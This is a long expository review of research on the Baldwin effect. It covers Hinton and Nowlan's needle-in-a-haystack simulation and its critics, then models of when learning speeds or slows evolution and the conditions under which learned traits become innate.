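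Harvey could not reproduce the 45% in the original graph. He suspected that a programming quirk had produced it, or that Hinton and Nowlan had drawn the graph by hand as a rough illustration. The exact height of their plateau is therefore not very reliable. Question marks persisted in all three versions of the simulation, so that finding is more reliable.

A similar stall occurs when something other than learning creates the slope. Houghton removed the question marks and let organisms cooperate in random groups of four. A group succeeds if, for each of the 20 genes, at least one member has a 1. The average number of 1s per organism rises quickly to 16 and then slowly towards 20, because a group whose members have 16 each succeeds 97% of the time. Without cooperation, Houghton's population never finds the solution. So learning is only one way to give an incomplete set of 1s some value, and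 any such help weakens selection once it works well enough.

### Can evolution find the needle without learning?

Hinton and Nowlan reported that their simulated population never solved the problem without learning. They argued that such a population would have trouble keeping the winning combination as well as finding it, because mating with an ordinary organism would usually break it up. They estimated that an organism with the right wiring would leave, on average, fewer than one equally good offspring without learning and more than one with it.

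John Maynard Smith (1987) repeated the argument in *When learning guides evolution*, a commentary in *Nature*. He imagined a sexual population of 1,000 in which half of all alleles are correct. The right combination would turn up about once in 1,000 generations, and mating would promptly destroy it. He expected asexual organisms to do much better, since they copy their genes unchanged. An asexual population of many millions would include some organisms with the right wiring, and selection would soon spread it.

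Santos and colleagues showed in 2015 that he was right about asexual populations but wrong about sexual ones. They ran the simulation without learning, using only 1s and 0s in equal numbers. In 14 of 100 runs, the right wiring spread to the whole population within 150 generations. In a larger set of runs, the probability was 0.172, with an average wait of 174 generations when it happened. With about 10,000 organisms instead of 1,000, success was almost certain.

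Mating does less damage than Maynard Smith supposed. An organism with the right wiring has 20 times the fitness of any other, so on average it is a parent of about 39 of the next 1,000 organisms. Each of those offspring takes its genes on one side of the crossover point from the correctly wired parent and the rest from the mate. If the mate supplies one gene, it is correct half the time; if it supplies two, both are correct a quarter of the time, and so on. Averaged over the 19 possible crossover points, the chance that an offspring has all the correct genes is about 1 in 19. The correctly wired organism therefore leaves about two offspring as fit as itself, and their numbers grow in later generations.

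This result depends heavily on half of the alleles being correct at the start, whereas only a quarter were in the original simulation. With a quarter correct, the same calculation gives about 0.7 good offspring rather than two, so Hinton and Nowlan's claim about offspring appears to hold under their own starting conditions. The chance that a random organism has all 20 correct alleles also falls from 1 in 2^20 to 1 in 2^40, a factor of about a million.

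For asexual organisms, Santos and colleagues considered an infinite population. Let Y be the fraction that has the right wiring. Each of these organisms leaves 20 offspring for every one that another organism leaves, so in the next generation the fraction is

20Y / (1 + 19Y).

This rule multiplies the odds, Y/(1 − Y), by exactly 20 in each generation. If a quarter of the alleles are correct, the odds start at about 1 to 2^40, or 1 to 1.1 trillion. After t generations they are about 20^t/2^40. They pass 1 to 1 in the tenth generation, and by the fourteenth there are about 1.5 million organisms with the right wiring for every one without it. Santos and colleagues give 15 generations, using a continuous approximation to the same rule.

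An earlier analysis by Fontanari and Meir, in *The Effect of Learning on the Evolution of Asexual Populations*, had implied a wait of about half a billion generations from the same starting point. Their method tracked only how common the correct alleles were, as if each generation reshuffled them at random among the genotypes. It therefore ignored the great advantage of asexual reproduction, which is that a winning combination stays together. José Fontanari was also an author of the later paper, which corrects this analysis.

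But an infinite population contains the solution from the first generation, however rare it is. The 14 generations measure how fast selection spreads an existing solution, not how long a population would take to find one. At odds of one in 1.1 trillion, even a population of a billion would almost certainly start without the solution, and with neither crossover nor mutation, it could never produce one.

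Santos and colleagues called Hinton and Nowlan's original claim untenable. The criticism is fair when applied to the word "never" and to Maynard Smith's version, which assumed that half of the alleles were correct, but it is too harsh on the main idea, since learning helps a great deal when correct alleles are scarce. In the 2015 paper's comparison with 20 genes, a million guesses per generation achieved about as much as 100,000 organisms without learning, so ten guesses were worth about one organism. Hinton and Nowlan had thought a guess almost as valuable as a new organism. Even at a tenth of the value, guessing is useful to any animal that can make ten attempts with fewer resources than it needs to produce one offspring.

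### Does the learned wiring become innate?

Two of the same authors, Fontanari and Santos, returned to the simulation in *The revival of the Baldwin Effect* with a different criticism. Hinton and Nowlan's graph shows 0s disappearing while question marks remain common, which demonstrates only the unsurprising result that selection favours the ability to learn. The question marks would also have to disappear to show that a learned trait becomes innate. When Fontanari and Santos repeated the original run, a question mark became fixed at one position in generation 91, after which the population could no longer reach the innate solution.

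They then ran the simulation a very large number of times, following each run until the correct genotype fixed or became impossible. With the original settings, all 20 positions ended up as 1 in about one run in six (probability 0.167), after an average of 2,026 generations. The population learns to solve the problem within about 20 generations, so even in the successful runs it takes roughly a hundred times as long to reach the point where it no longer needs to learn.

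Without learning, the probability was about 10^−7. Fontanari and Santos estimated this figure by fitting a curve to populations in which more than 34% of alleles were correct at the start and extending it down to 25%. Even if the true probability were a hundred times higher, learning would still improve the odds more than ten-thousandfold. This result is the best evidence from the model for the innateness claim, which Hinton and Nowlan's simulation had made famous thirty years earlier.

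The success rate with learning, 0.167, is almost the same as the rate without learning in the 2015 paper, 0.172. This is a coincidence, because the learners started with a quarter of their alleles correct and the non-learners started with half.

Fontanari and Santos found that learning can also make the innate solution less likely. They varied the starting mix, keeping 1s and 0s equally common and making all other alleles question marks. Learning had this effect when question marks were rare, so that nearly half of the alleles were correct. This is probably because crossover could then assemble the complete set of 1s without help, while learning let organisms with a few question marks do almost as well as those with none. Their fitted curve also implies an improvement of 24 orders of magnitude when only a tenth of the alleles are correct, but the populations they used to fit the curve were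 far from that proportion.

More learning is not always better. With 20 genes, the innate solution was most likely to become fixed in the population when organisms could make about 256 (2^8) guesses, roughly a quarter of the number Hinton and Nowlan used. If organisms can make very few guesses, only those with almost nothing left to learn succeed, and most of the slope disappears. If they can make a great many, they all learn easily, so being born with the right wiring brings almost no benefit. Belew had suggested that Hinton and Nowlan chose their numbers carefully, but a smaller number of guesses would have been more likely to make the wiring innate.

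Selection wouldn't settle on the best number of guesses either. In another experiment, Fontanari and Santos let each organism inherit its own maximum, initially anywhere from 1 to 2,000. In the runs that reached the innate solution, the larger maximums tended to win. Much of this is because the fitness formula penalizes the share of allowed guesses used rather than the number. An organism that succeeds on its hundredth guess has a fitness of 18.1 if it was allowed 1,000, but only 12.6 if it was allowed 256. This result may not carry over to real animals, because an animal that spends a hundred days learning to feed itself loses the same amount of time however many days it could have spent.

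The innate solution also becomes less likely as the task gets longer, unless the population grows. When fixation is fairly rare, its probability stays about the same if N^5/2^L does, where N is the number of organisms and L the number of genes. Doubling the population therefore makes up for five more genes.

Morgan, Suchow and Griffiths (2020), in *What the Baldwin Effect affects depends on the nature of plasticity*, sum up this and related work by saying that plasticity makes a useful trait first appear sooner but ultimately slows its genetic fixation. In Hinton and Nowlan's simulation, however, when correct alleles are scarce, a population without learning almost never reaches fixation, so there is little for learning to slow down. Learning slows fixation later, once most organisms can already learn the wiring quickly.

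### What the model assumes

Organisms in the simulation can tell when their network is right, so they stop guessing and keep the settings that worked. Otherwise they would keep changing their switches and lose the solution as soon as they found it. Hinton and Nowlan acknowledged that this ability must exist before the Baldwin effect can begin. Belew thought it absurd that an animal could know when its own wiring is correct, but not that it could know when it has found something good. A hungry bird can notice that it has reached a seed without understanding its brain. The assumption is harder to defend for habits whose benefits arrive late or go unnoticed, such as avoiding a food that causes illness weeks later.

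The guessing is cruder than any real learning, since each attempt ignores all the earlier ones. Hinton and Nowlan argued that better learning would only strengthen their case, and Belew likewise treated random guessing as a lower limit on what learning can do. This is true of finding the solution but less clear for making it innate, because Fontanari and Santos found that learning can be too easy. A better learner might find the right wiring sooner, leaving even less selection pressure to make it innate.

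The model also gives each connection its own gene. Hinton and Nowlan did not believe real genes work this way, but thought learning would still help if each gene affected many connections. Belew was more cautious, because the development that leads from genes to brains is very complicated. He also noticed that the model treats present and absent connections alike, whereas in most artificial neural networks learning can weaken an existing connection to nothing but can't create a missing one. In such a network, wrongly including a connection would do less harm than wrongly leaving one out.

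Plasticity is common from the start, and its only disadvantage is the guesses an organism uses. The simulation therefore doesn't explain how the ability to learn evolved. It also gives organisms enough guesses for the task. They start with an average of ten plastic alleles, which have 1,024 possible settings, and each organism gets 1,000 guesses. Santos and colleagues calculated that with 30 genes and the same number of guesses, even an arbitrarily large population would need more than 1,000 generations to find the solution.

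In Hinton and Nowlan's simulation, the right wiring never changes. Biologists often explain learning as a way to cope with unpredictable surroundings. Hinton and Nowlan accepted that explanation, but their own argument was about predictable problems whose solution needs many genes to be right at once.

The simulation's most important assumption is that a network gains no benefit until every connection is correct, which makes the solution a needle in a haystack. Santos and colleagues doubt that such fitness landscapes are ever relevant in nature, since complex organs normally evolve from simpler versions that were already useful. If each correct connection brought even a small benefit, selection could build the network gradually without learning. Other critics, including Ancel in 2000, argued that learning speeds up evolution only under certain conditions.

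Hinton and Nowlan had largely conceded this in advance. They wrote that the effect works only where the landscape would be hard to search without learning or some other adaptive process, and that biologists who think natural landscapes already have good slopes will find it of little interest. But they warned those biologists that, while the success of evolution is a good reason to believe the slopes exist, it doesn't show that they would exist if organisms could not adapt during their lives.

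## When learning speeds evolution up and when it slows it down

Natural selection acts on relative differences in fitness. If one bird leaves twice as many chicks as its neighbour, its genes spread equally fast whether the numbers are two and one or twenty and ten. If learning triples every animal's fitness, the speed of evolution therefore stays the same. Learning speeds up evolution when it widens the relative differences between genotypes, and slows it down when it narrows them.

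Hinton and Nowlan's simulation is an extreme case of learning widening fitness differences, because nearly all the genotypes were equally unfit without it. In other models, learning slowed evolution. Sznajder, Sabelis and Egas (2012) reviewed these models in *How adaptive learning affects evolution* and attributed the conflicting results to differences in how the models represent learning, how they calculate fitness, and over what period they measure the speed of evolution.

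### The gain function

Paenke, Kawecki and Sendhoff (2009), in *The Influence of Learning on Evolution*, turned the principle into a test. They describe each genotype by a number x, such as the strength of an inborn preference. Without learning, the phenotype is also x, and its fitness is f(x). Learning changes the phenotype to l(x), which has fitness f(l(x)). The gain function is the ratio of the two:

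g(x) = f(l(x)) / f(x).

A gain of 1.5 means that learning raises a genotype's fitness by half. Suppose that fitness increases with x. If g also increases with x, the genotypes that were already fitter gain proportionally more, and learning speeds up evolution. If g decreases with x, learning slows evolution down, and if g is constant, learning doesn't change its speed.

A population of two shows why. Let x₁ be the lower genotype and x₂ the higher, and let each leave offspring in proportion to its fitness. Without learning, the average genotype of the offspring is

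x₁ + (x₂ − x₁) · f(x₂) / (f(x₁) + f(x₂)).

Mutation does not change this average if it is equally likely to go in either direction. The fraction on the right is the fitter individual's share of the total fitness, and the larger it is, the further evolution moves in one generation. Learning increases that share exactly when f(l(x₂))/f(l(x₁)) > f(x₂)/f(x₁), or equivalently when g(x₂) > g(x₁). Paenke and colleagues then prove the result for a population of any size by adding individuals one at a time.

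Paenke, Kawecki and Sendhoff had reached this result by a shorter route in *On the Influence of Lifetime Learning on Selection Pressure*. They start from the selection gradient, f′(x)/f(x), which is the proportional change in fitness for a small change in genotype, or equivalently the slope of the logarithm of fitness. Learning adds g′(x)/g(x) to this slope, so it strengthens selection wherever g is rising. Another version, *Influence of plasticity and learning on evolution under directional selection* (Paenke, Sendhoff and Kawecki, 2007), compares different degrees of plasticity and also covers random variation in development.

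The test requires fitness to rise steadily across the range of genotypes in the population, and the gain function to either rise or fall steadily across the same range. The prediction is exact only for a single generation, in which the learners and non-learners start with the same genotypes. Once one population evolves further than the other, the two cover different ranges of genotypes, and the prediction becomes approximate.

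Biologists can also use the test in reverse, to infer from the speed of evolution whether the gain function rose or fell. Paenke and colleagues did this for a selection experiment in which learning sped up the evolution of fruit flies' preference for one fruit and slowed it for another.

### The hiding effect

The biologist Daniel Papaj published a model in 1994 in which learning always slows evolution. His insects have to adapt to an environment with only one kind of host plant. An insect's response to the plant is a number z, and the best response is 1. The insect is born with the response x that its genotype specifies, and after t learning trials its response is

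z = 1 − (1 − x)e^(−Lt),

where L is the rate of learning. Every insect closes the same fraction of its remaining gap at each trial, so those born furthest from the best response improve most.

Papaj based fitness on the insect's average response over its life. Over a lifetime of T trials, the average gap is the inborn gap multiplied by (1 − e^(−LT))/LT. With L = 0.06 and T = 100, LT is 6 and the multiplier is about 0.166, so learning removes about five sixths of the average gap. Fitness is 1 − (1 − z)², where z is now the lifetime average.

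| Genotype x | Fitness without learning | Fitness with learning | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.51 | 0.986 | 1.93 |
| 0.6 | 0.84 | 0.996 | 1.19 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.9997 | 1.01 |

Without learning, an insect with genotype 0.6 is 65% fitter than one with genotype 0.3. Learning makes both insects much fitter and reduces that advantage to about 1%. In a population of just these two insects, the average genotype would rise from 0.45 to 0.487 in one generation without learning, but only to 0.4507 with it, which is about fifty times slower.

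Giles Mayley later named this the hiding effect because learning lets genetically worse individuals catch up with better ones and so hides their genetic differences from selection. In Papaj's model, the effect occurs at every learning rate and every length of life. Paenke and colleagues show that the gain from learning in this model always falls as the genotype approaches the best response.

The timing of learning also matters, because an animal that learns late relies on its inborn behaviour for most of its life. If every genotype follows a learning curve of the same shape, late learning weakens the effect on evolution but does not reverse it. If the curves differ, timing alone can speed evolution up or slow it down. In one example from Paenke and colleagues, learning eventually triples every individual's fitness, which would not change the speed of evolution if it happened at birth. But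 when the worst genotypes improve mostly late in life and the best ones improve early, lifetime fitness rises by 40% for the worst and 160% for the best, so learning speeds evolution up. If the two curves are swapped, learning slows evolution down.

### Equal help for everyone

Learning can also help every individual by the same amount, but its effect on evolution then depends on whether that amount is measured in fitness or in phenotype. If learning adds the same amount of fitness to every individual, it always slows evolution. Suppose one bird would leave one chick without learning and another would leave two, and learning adds three to each. They now leave four and five, so the better bird's advantage falls from 100% to 25%.

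Learning can slow evolution down even if fitter individuals gain more from it. Suppose fitness without learning is x, and learning adds the square root of x. A genotype with fitness 0.25 gains 0.5 and one with fitness 1 gains 1, so learning triples the fitness of the first but only doubles that of the second. If learning instead adds x², the gain function (fitness with learning divided by fitness without it) is 1 + x. Evolution then speeds up because this ratio rises with x.

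If learning shifts every phenotype by the same distance δ towards the best one, the gain function is f(x + δ)/f(x), and its logarithm is ln f(x + δ) − ln f(x). This difference grows with x only if the slope of ln f increases with x. Learning therefore speeds up evolution if the second derivative of log fitness is positive and slows it down if it is negative.

It may seem enough for the fitness curve to be convex, meaning that it gets steeper as x increases, since a shift then adds more fitness to genotypes that are already fitter. Paenke and colleagues use an S-shaped curve to show that it is not. Their fitness function is

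f(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

which is convex for all negative z. A shift of 0.25 raises the fitness of genotype −3 from 0.047 to 0.060, and that of genotype −1 from 0.269 to 0.321. The fitter genotype gains four times as much fitness, but this is an increase of only 19%, compared with 27% for the other. The borderline case is exponential growth, in which a fixed shift multiplies every genotype's fitness by the same factor. For such a shift to speed up evolution, fitness must rise faster than exponentially. Few traits are likely to meet that condition for long.

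Learning is more likely to speed up evolution if better genotypes learn more. Paenke and colleagues call this progressive learning. In their example, learning changes x to x + e^x, so genotype −3 moves by only 0.05, while genotype 0 moves by 1. On the same S-shaped curve, learning raises fitness by about 5% at genotype −3 and by 47% at 0.14, where the gain function peaks. Beyond that point, fitness is approaching its ceiling of 1, so larger improvements in the phenotype raise fitness by less, and the gain falls to 34% at genotype 1.

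They simulated this with 100 asexual individuals that started near −3, and averaged the results of 1,000 runs. The learners moved ahead at first. Their lead was largest at generation 159, before their average genotype reached the peak of the gain function at generation 184. The lead stopped growing early because the learners had reached a gentler part of the slope, while the non-learners behind them were still under strong selection. The non-learners later overtook them. Comparing the two groups at generation 150 would therefore suggest that learning speeds up evolution, while comparing only the final stages would suggest that it slows evolution down.

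### Ancel's objection

Learning therefore widens relative differences only on rather special slopes, and the American biologist Lauren Ancel argued that supporters of the Baldwin effect had relied on an especially favourable one. In *Undermining the Baldwin expediting effect*, Ancel (2000) coined the term "Baldwin expediting effect" for the claim that plasticity speeds up evolution towards a target phenotype. The models that demonstrated this effect gave one phenotype high fitness and all the others the same lower fitness. Ancel used two kinds of model to show that with other fitness functions, whether plasticity speeds up evolution depends heavily on the shape of the function and on where the population starts.

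Ancel also objected to using the expediting effect to explain why plasticity evolves, an objection that would hold even if the effect were common. Plasticity that speeds up evolution does not necessarily make organisms fitter, and selection favours traits that raise fitness now rather than traits that will help distant descendants adapt sooner.

The American biologist Steven Frank gives a simple account of how plasticity changes a landscape. Frank (2011), in *Natural selection. II. Developmental variability and evolutionary rate*, starts from the fact that one genotype produces a range of phenotypes, called its reaction norm. The fitness that matters for evolution is the average over that range:

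F(x̄) = Σ p(x | x̄) f(x),

where x̄ is the genotype's average phenotype, p(x | x̄) is the probability that it produces phenotype x, and f(x) is that phenotype's fitness. Averaging lowers the peaks of the landscape and fills in its valleys.

If a single hill and the range of phenotypes are both bell-shaped, with variances σ² and γ², the smoothed hill has variance σ² + γ². Suppose the two variances are equal. A genotype three standard deviations from the hill's peak becomes almost seven times as fit, because some of its offspring develop much better phenotypes. Yet the selection gradient halves everywhere on the hill, so evolution towards the peak slows down. At the peak, fitness falls by 29%, because any deviation from the best phenotype lowers fitness.

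This calculation shows why the survival claim and the speed claim need not both hold. If a changed environment would kill every individual below some threshold, a wide range of phenotypes may let a few survive, so that selection can act on them. But too wide a range lowers the whole hill. In one of Frank's examples, it lowers the peak so far that a genotype which survived with moderate variation dies out again. Moderate plasticity may therefore be best for survival, and *The Baldwin effect reloaded* reaches the same conclusion for populations that must adapt to avoid extinction.

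### Crossing valleys

Smoothing can also help a population reach the highest of several peaks. Without it, selection tends to hold the population on the nearest peak, even if a much higher one lies beyond a valley of less fit genotypes. Frank gives an example with three peaks whose heights are in the ratio 1 to 4 to 13. A wide enough range of phenotypes merges them into a single hill that rises steadily to where the highest peak was, although its summit is only about 36% as high as that peak.

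Borenstein, Meilijson and Ruppin (2006), in *The effect of phenotypic plasticity on evolution in multipeaked fitness landscapes*, calculated how much time this could save. Borenstein (2006), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Adaptive Populations*, a doctoral thesis, includes the full analysis. It represents a population as a single point that moves along a line of genotypes, one step at a time, from 0 to the best genotype at N. At position i, the point steps forward with probability pᵢ and back with probability qᵢ = 1 − pᵢ. The step towards the fitter neighbour is the more likely one. The expected time to reach N is

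N + 2 Σ (ρᵢ · ρᵢ₊₁ · … · ρⱼ), where ρ = q/p,

and the sum covers every unbroken stretch of positions between 0 and N.

The ratios are below 1 on an uphill slope, so their products soon become negligible, but above 1 on a downhill slope, so their products grow exponentially. Suppose the best genotype is 100 steps away. Reaching it takes about 300 steps if a forward step is always twice as likely as a backward one, 10,000 on flat ground, where the two are equally likely, and about 5 × 10^30 if a backward step is always twice as likely as a forward one.

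The deepest descent on the way, which Borenstein calls the drawdown, therefore largely determines the total time. Learning can make that descent shallower. Suppose every individual climbs to the top of its nearest peak by learning before it breeds. All the genotypes on one hill then have the same fitness, and the landscape becomes a staircase. A population that had to descend from a peak of height 5 to a valley of height 1 before reaching a peak of height 7 now crosses flat ground and then steps up. If the next peak is only 4 high, the population still has to descend, but by one unit instead of four.

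The same figures explain why earlier results conflicted. Borenstein points out that most of the simulations in which learning sped up evolution used complicated landscapes, while most of the mathematical studies in which it slowed evolution used a single smooth hill. When learning flattens the slope, evolution takes 10,000 steps whether it has to climb a single hill or cross a deep valley. Without learning, the hill takes only 300 steps, but the valley is almost impossible to cross.

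These results agree with Papaj's, because the hiding effect makes the crossing easier. When learning lets poor genotypes catch up, it weakens the selection that holds a population on its current peak. Paenke and colleagues make this connection themselves, but their test cannot predict how long a crossing will take, because that depends on unlikely events and the gain function describes only the average movement.

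Borenstein tested the argument on a line of 200 genotypes with several fitness peaks. With learning, all 100 simulated populations reached the highest peak within 16,200 generations. Without learning, 67 of 100 had not even reached the fourth peak after 200,000 generations. Learning helped less once a population had reached the highest peak. When individuals could always learn their way to the top, selection did not favour the genotype at the peak's centre, so their genotypes drifted around its slopes. Populations with limited learning came closer to the best genotype. In a further comparison, populations with ten learning steps per lifetime reached the highest peak fastest, while most with fewer than six never reached it.

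A single moving point is a crude substitute for a population, and Borenstein concedes that large mutations could jump over a valley without any learning. The argument also depends on the assumption that the phenotypes an individual can reach resemble those of its mutated offspring. Ancel and Walter Fontana found no speed-up in RNA molecules, which can fold into several shapes, even though the shapes available to one molecule resemble those of its mutants. This was because plasticity helped only close to a new shape, and getting that close took most of the time.

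Saito, Ishihara and Kaneko (2012), in *The Baldwin effect under multi-peaked fitness landscapes*, repeated the analysis with a whole population. Their landscape is an endless row of equal peaks, with fitness 1 + cos αx, and each individual's phenotype varies randomly around its genotype with variance Σ. The average fitness of genotype g is then

1 + e^(−α²Σ/2) cos αg.

With no variation, the peaks have a fitness of 2 and the valleys 0. When α²Σ = 1, the peaks fall to 1.61 and the valleys rise to 0.39. More variation always makes the population move between peaks more often, but it also lowers average fitness.

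With too much variation, the population cannot stay on any peak and spreads out across the landscape. Its average fitness falls to 1, the same as if there were no selection. Biologists call this collapse an error catastrophe and usually attribute it to a high mutation rate. Saito and colleagues show that random variation in phenotypes can help cause it. In the example above, this variation reduces the mutation rate the population can tolerate before collapsing by roughly 40%.

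Their conclusion that variation "always accelerates" evolution should be interpreted carefully. All the peaks in their main model are equally high, so a population that moves between them faster explores more but does not become better adapted. The extra exploration is useful only if some peaks elsewhere are higher. The result also concerns random variation, whereas a learning animal tends to improve its behaviour, so learning may not reduce average fitness as much.

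### Does learning help more with complex traits?

Random variation becomes much less useful as the number of traits grows, because a good change in one trait often comes with bad changes in others. Frank added a second trait to the three-peak example, with only a narrow band of viable values. When phenotypes varied widely in both traits, the smoothed summit fell to about 1% of the original highest peak, well below even the lowest peak. Selection would act strongly against so much variation, even if it created a smooth path.

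Frank suggests two ways around this problem. Genetic differences can spread a population widely, so that each genotype needs to explore only its own neighbourhood. Alternatively, learning can bring phenotypes close to a good combination, which random variation can then produce. The vertebrate immune system uses the first method. It makes many genetically different antibody-producing cells, each of which binds weakly to a range of foreign molecules. Those that bind to an invader multiply, and mutation and selection then improve the fit.

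Burtsev, Anokhin and Bateson (2024), in *Facilitation of Evolution by Plasticity Scales with Phenotypic Complexity*, found that plasticity helps evolution more as complexity grows. Their simulated organisms build a series of "functional systems", each of which needs all C of its elements to work. Development stops at the first incomplete system, and fitness is the number of complete ones. A plastic organism, however, has a fixed number of trials to complete that system. As in the earlier example of a five-part behaviour, each trial has an even chance of supplying each missing element and succeeds only if it supplies them all. After a success, the organism can use its remaining trials on the next system.

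Each population had 500 organisms and evolved for 25,000 generations. Offspring did not inherit elements that their parents had acquired. With 20 elements per system and a mutation rate of 0.0002 per gene, populations without plasticity accumulated an average of 14.3 systems, while plastic populations accumulated 45.1. The plastic populations reached 14.3 after only 2,458 generations.

Burtsev and colleagues then compared systems of 10, 20 and 40 elements. Both kinds of population evolved more slowly with larger systems, but the plastic ones slowed down less. Averaged over a range of mutation rates, plasticity sped up evolution about 40-fold with 40 elements, four times as much as with 10. The speed-up was greatest at a mutation rate of 0.0001. At lower rates, mutations that could replace a learned element were scarce, and at higher rates, mutation kept breaking systems that organisms had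 already inherited.

This does not contradict Frank's result, because the two models treat plasticity differently. In Frank's example, variation can spoil a trait that was already good. In the 2024 simulation, plasticity can add a missing element but never removes one that is present, so a failed trial does no damage. The organisms also begin with about 86% of their elements in place. A new system of 40 elements therefore lacks only five or six on average, which gives each trial roughly a 2% chance of success. If the organisms began with half, the chance would be about one in a million.

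Each new system is also an all-or-nothing task, like Hinton and Nowlan's needle in a haystack. The simulation therefore shows that the advantage of learning grows with the size of such a task, but this may not hold for every complex trait.

In this simulation, an organism that inherits a whole system can spend its trials on the next one and gain more fitness, so selection continues to replace learned elements with inherited ones. In the 1987 model, by contrast, an organism that could learn the wiring quickly had almost nothing left to gain from inheriting it. A single trial per lifetime sped up evolution considerably in the simulation, and additional trials helped at first, but hiding still occurred in the populations with the most trials, which evolved fewer inherited systems.

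## Which learned traits become innate and which stay learned

Learning can change the speed of evolution without any learned trait becoming innate. *No Pain, No Gain* (Mayley, 1996) gives two conditions for a learned trait to become innate, which is called genetic assimilation. Learning the trait must have drawbacks, so that animals benefit from no longer having to learn it, and small genetic changes must be able to produce the phenotype that animals reach by learning. The environment must also stay much the same until the innate trait has replaced the learned one.

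### Learning must cost something

As well as taking time and risking harmful mistakes, learning uses energy, because an animal has to grow and run the machinery for it. Mayley subtracts all these costs from the fitness that the learned behaviour brings. If an animal is born with behaviour I and learns behaviour J, its fitness is

F = f(J) − C(I, J),

where f(J) is the fitness of an animal born with J, and C is the cost of getting from I to J. Once every animal can learn J, f(J) is the same for all of them, and selection can act only on differences in C. If learning is free, there are none.

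Mayley tested this with 100 simulated individuals, each with a genotype of twenty 1s and 0s. The phenotype started as a copy of the genotype, and learning could change a single 0 in it to a 1. Fitness was the number of 1s in the phenotype. When learning didn't reduce fitness, only about 15% of the final population had inherited all twenty 1s, roughly what mutation would produce if selection didn't favor them over individuals that had to learn the last 1. When learning reduced fitness by half a point, the figure was 90%, which was close to the maximum because a tenth of all offspring carried a new mutation.

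Mayley's simulation chose parents by rank, so a penalty of only half a point out of twenty had a strong effect. A penalty of a hundredth of a point would have put the parents in the same order. In a natural population, genetic drift can overwhelm such a small difference, as it helped to do in Hinton and Nowlan's simulation, where the question marks persisted.

The condition is not met at all in simulations that score individuals only after they have finished learning. An individual that needed its whole training period then scores the same as one that needed none, so selection does not favour the second.

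### Small genetic changes must produce what animals learn

Mayley's other condition, neighbourhood correlation, is that similar phenotypes must come from similar genotypes. If a bird learns a trick through a slight change in its brain, but being born with that change would take a dozen simultaneous mutations, its descendants may keep learning the trick indefinitely.

To break the condition, Mayley changed how genotypes produced phenotypes. If a genotype had an even number of 1s, the phenotype was still a copy of it, but if the number was odd, the phenotype had every digit reversed. With four digits, an individual with phenotype 0111 needs to learn only one digit to reach 1111. But its genotype is 1000, which is three mutations away from 1111, the genotype that produces phenotype 1111. With 20 digits, the gap is 19 mutations. Under this rule, practically every individual was still learning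 at the end, whether or not learning had a cost.

The experiment is less decisive than it looks, because evolution without learning also struggled under this rule. Scrambling the genetics made all adaptation difficult, not just assimilation. Mayley also allowed only one mutation at a time and no crossover, and conceded that freer genetic change would make the condition less strict.

The brain is the most important case in which it is doubtful that learned traits become innate. Downing, in *Development and the Baldwin Effect*, points out that a human brain has about 100 billion neurons. Even if each could only be on or off, they would have 2^100,000,000,000 possible states, compared with a few tens of thousands of genes. No single behaviour corresponds to a gene, so a learned behaviour has no obvious route into the genome. Instincts do exist, as Spalding's turkeys showed, but the mismatch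 between brain states and genes makes it unlikely that the genetic route to an instinct usually follows the same small steps as learning.

Downing suggests that a general talent could become innate, rather than specific learned knowledge. A chess player who memorises openings changes connections in particular parts of the brain, and no mutation could give a child knowledge of those openings. A few mutations could, however, alter the levels of certain signalling chemicals across a whole brain region, and so give the child a better memory for sequences. The child would still have to learn chess, but the better memory would help.

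### The environment must stay stable for long enough

If the environment changes before selection has replaced learning, the half-finished instinct may become useless. Scheiner, Barfield and Holt (2017), in *The genetics of phenotypic plasticity. XV. Genetic assimilation, the Baldwin effect*, used a simulation to find out how long the replacement takes. Each animal has one trait, with the value

T = N + bEP + z.

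N is the combined effect of ten genes that act in the same way in every environment. P is the combined effect of ten plastic genes, whose influence depends on the environment E and on a constant b that sets how strongly they act. The last term, z, is random. The best value of the trait is always equal to E, and a young animal survives to breed with probability

exp(−(T − E)²/2).

An animal one unit from the best value had a 61% chance of surviving, and one three units away had a 1% chance. In some runs, plasticity itself lowered survival, multiplying it by exp(−P²/2) even if the animal never used it. In others, plastic development was less accurate than fixed development.

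Up to 256 pairs bred in each generation, and each pair had four offspring. After 1,000 generations in a constant environment, the best trait value shifted permanently by two to four units. Nearly every population adapted or died out within 20 generations of the shift. Among the survivors, plasticity usually rose quickly for about 25 generations. If it carried no fitness penalty and was accurate, it then levelled off and persisted, as Mayley's cost condition would predict. If it carried a penalty or was inaccurate, the other genes gradually replaced it over hundreds of generations.

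Scheiner and colleagues concluded that most habitats would change again before plasticity was replaced, which would renew selection for it. The slow replacement is a simulation result, but the comparison with real habitats is a judgement that depends on the species. Five hundred generations is more than 12,000 years for humans, but only about 40 years for an insect that breeds every month. Some features of the world, such as gravity or the cycle of day and night, last far longer than any habitat.

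According to Scheiner and colleagues, there is little evidence that plasticity has drawbacks in multicellular organisms, except under severe stress. They suggest that selection may already have removed the kinds that did. But they count only drawbacks that lower fitness even when the trait has reached its best value. This excludes the days a young bird wastes and the dangerous mistakes it makes while learning, so learning may have drawbacks even where studies of plasticity find none.

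In the simulations, plasticity that carried no survival penalty made extinction less likely after a jump, and a little plasticity beforehand helped a great deal. When plasticity did carry a penalty, it could do more harm than good if the jump was small. For example, if b is 0.2 and P is 1 in the formulas, plasticity closes a fifth of the gap, but its penalty reduces survival by 39%. Overall, plasticity then raises the chance that an animal with no random deviation survives a three-unit jump from 1.1% to 3.4%, but lowers its chance of surviving a one-unit jump from 61% to 44%.

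The simulations also included environments that changed by the same amount each generation for 1,000 generations. Plasticity without a fitness penalty again reduced extinction, and it evolved until it accounted for nearly all of the populations' adjustment to the change. Plasticity with a fitness penalty also kept increasing, but the penalty grew with it, and more populations died out over time. When b was between 0.1 and 0.3, these populations survived less often than populations with no plasticity. Continual change therefore favours traits that stay plastic, even when plasticity makes a population more likely to die out.

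### Which parts of a trait become innate first

Most complex behaviours have several parts, and selection can act on each differently. In the simulations by Morgan and colleagues, 1,000 asexual organisms each needed ten elements of a trait. For each element, an organism had either an innate allele, which guaranteed it, or a plastic allele, which supplied it with probability p. Plasticity did not directly reduce fitness, but it sometimes failed to supply the element. Mutation produced plastic alleles nine times as often as innate ones, so without selection only 10% of alleles would have been innate.

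In the simplest version, the benefits of the elements add up. If an element adds f to fitness and organisms learn it with probability p, the innate allele adds f(1 − p) more on average than the plastic one. For an element worth 0.1, that advantage is 0.05 if organisms learn it half the time and 0.01 if they learn it nine times out of ten. Selection therefore made the important elements and the ones that were hard to learn innate most often, and left the rest mostly to learning.

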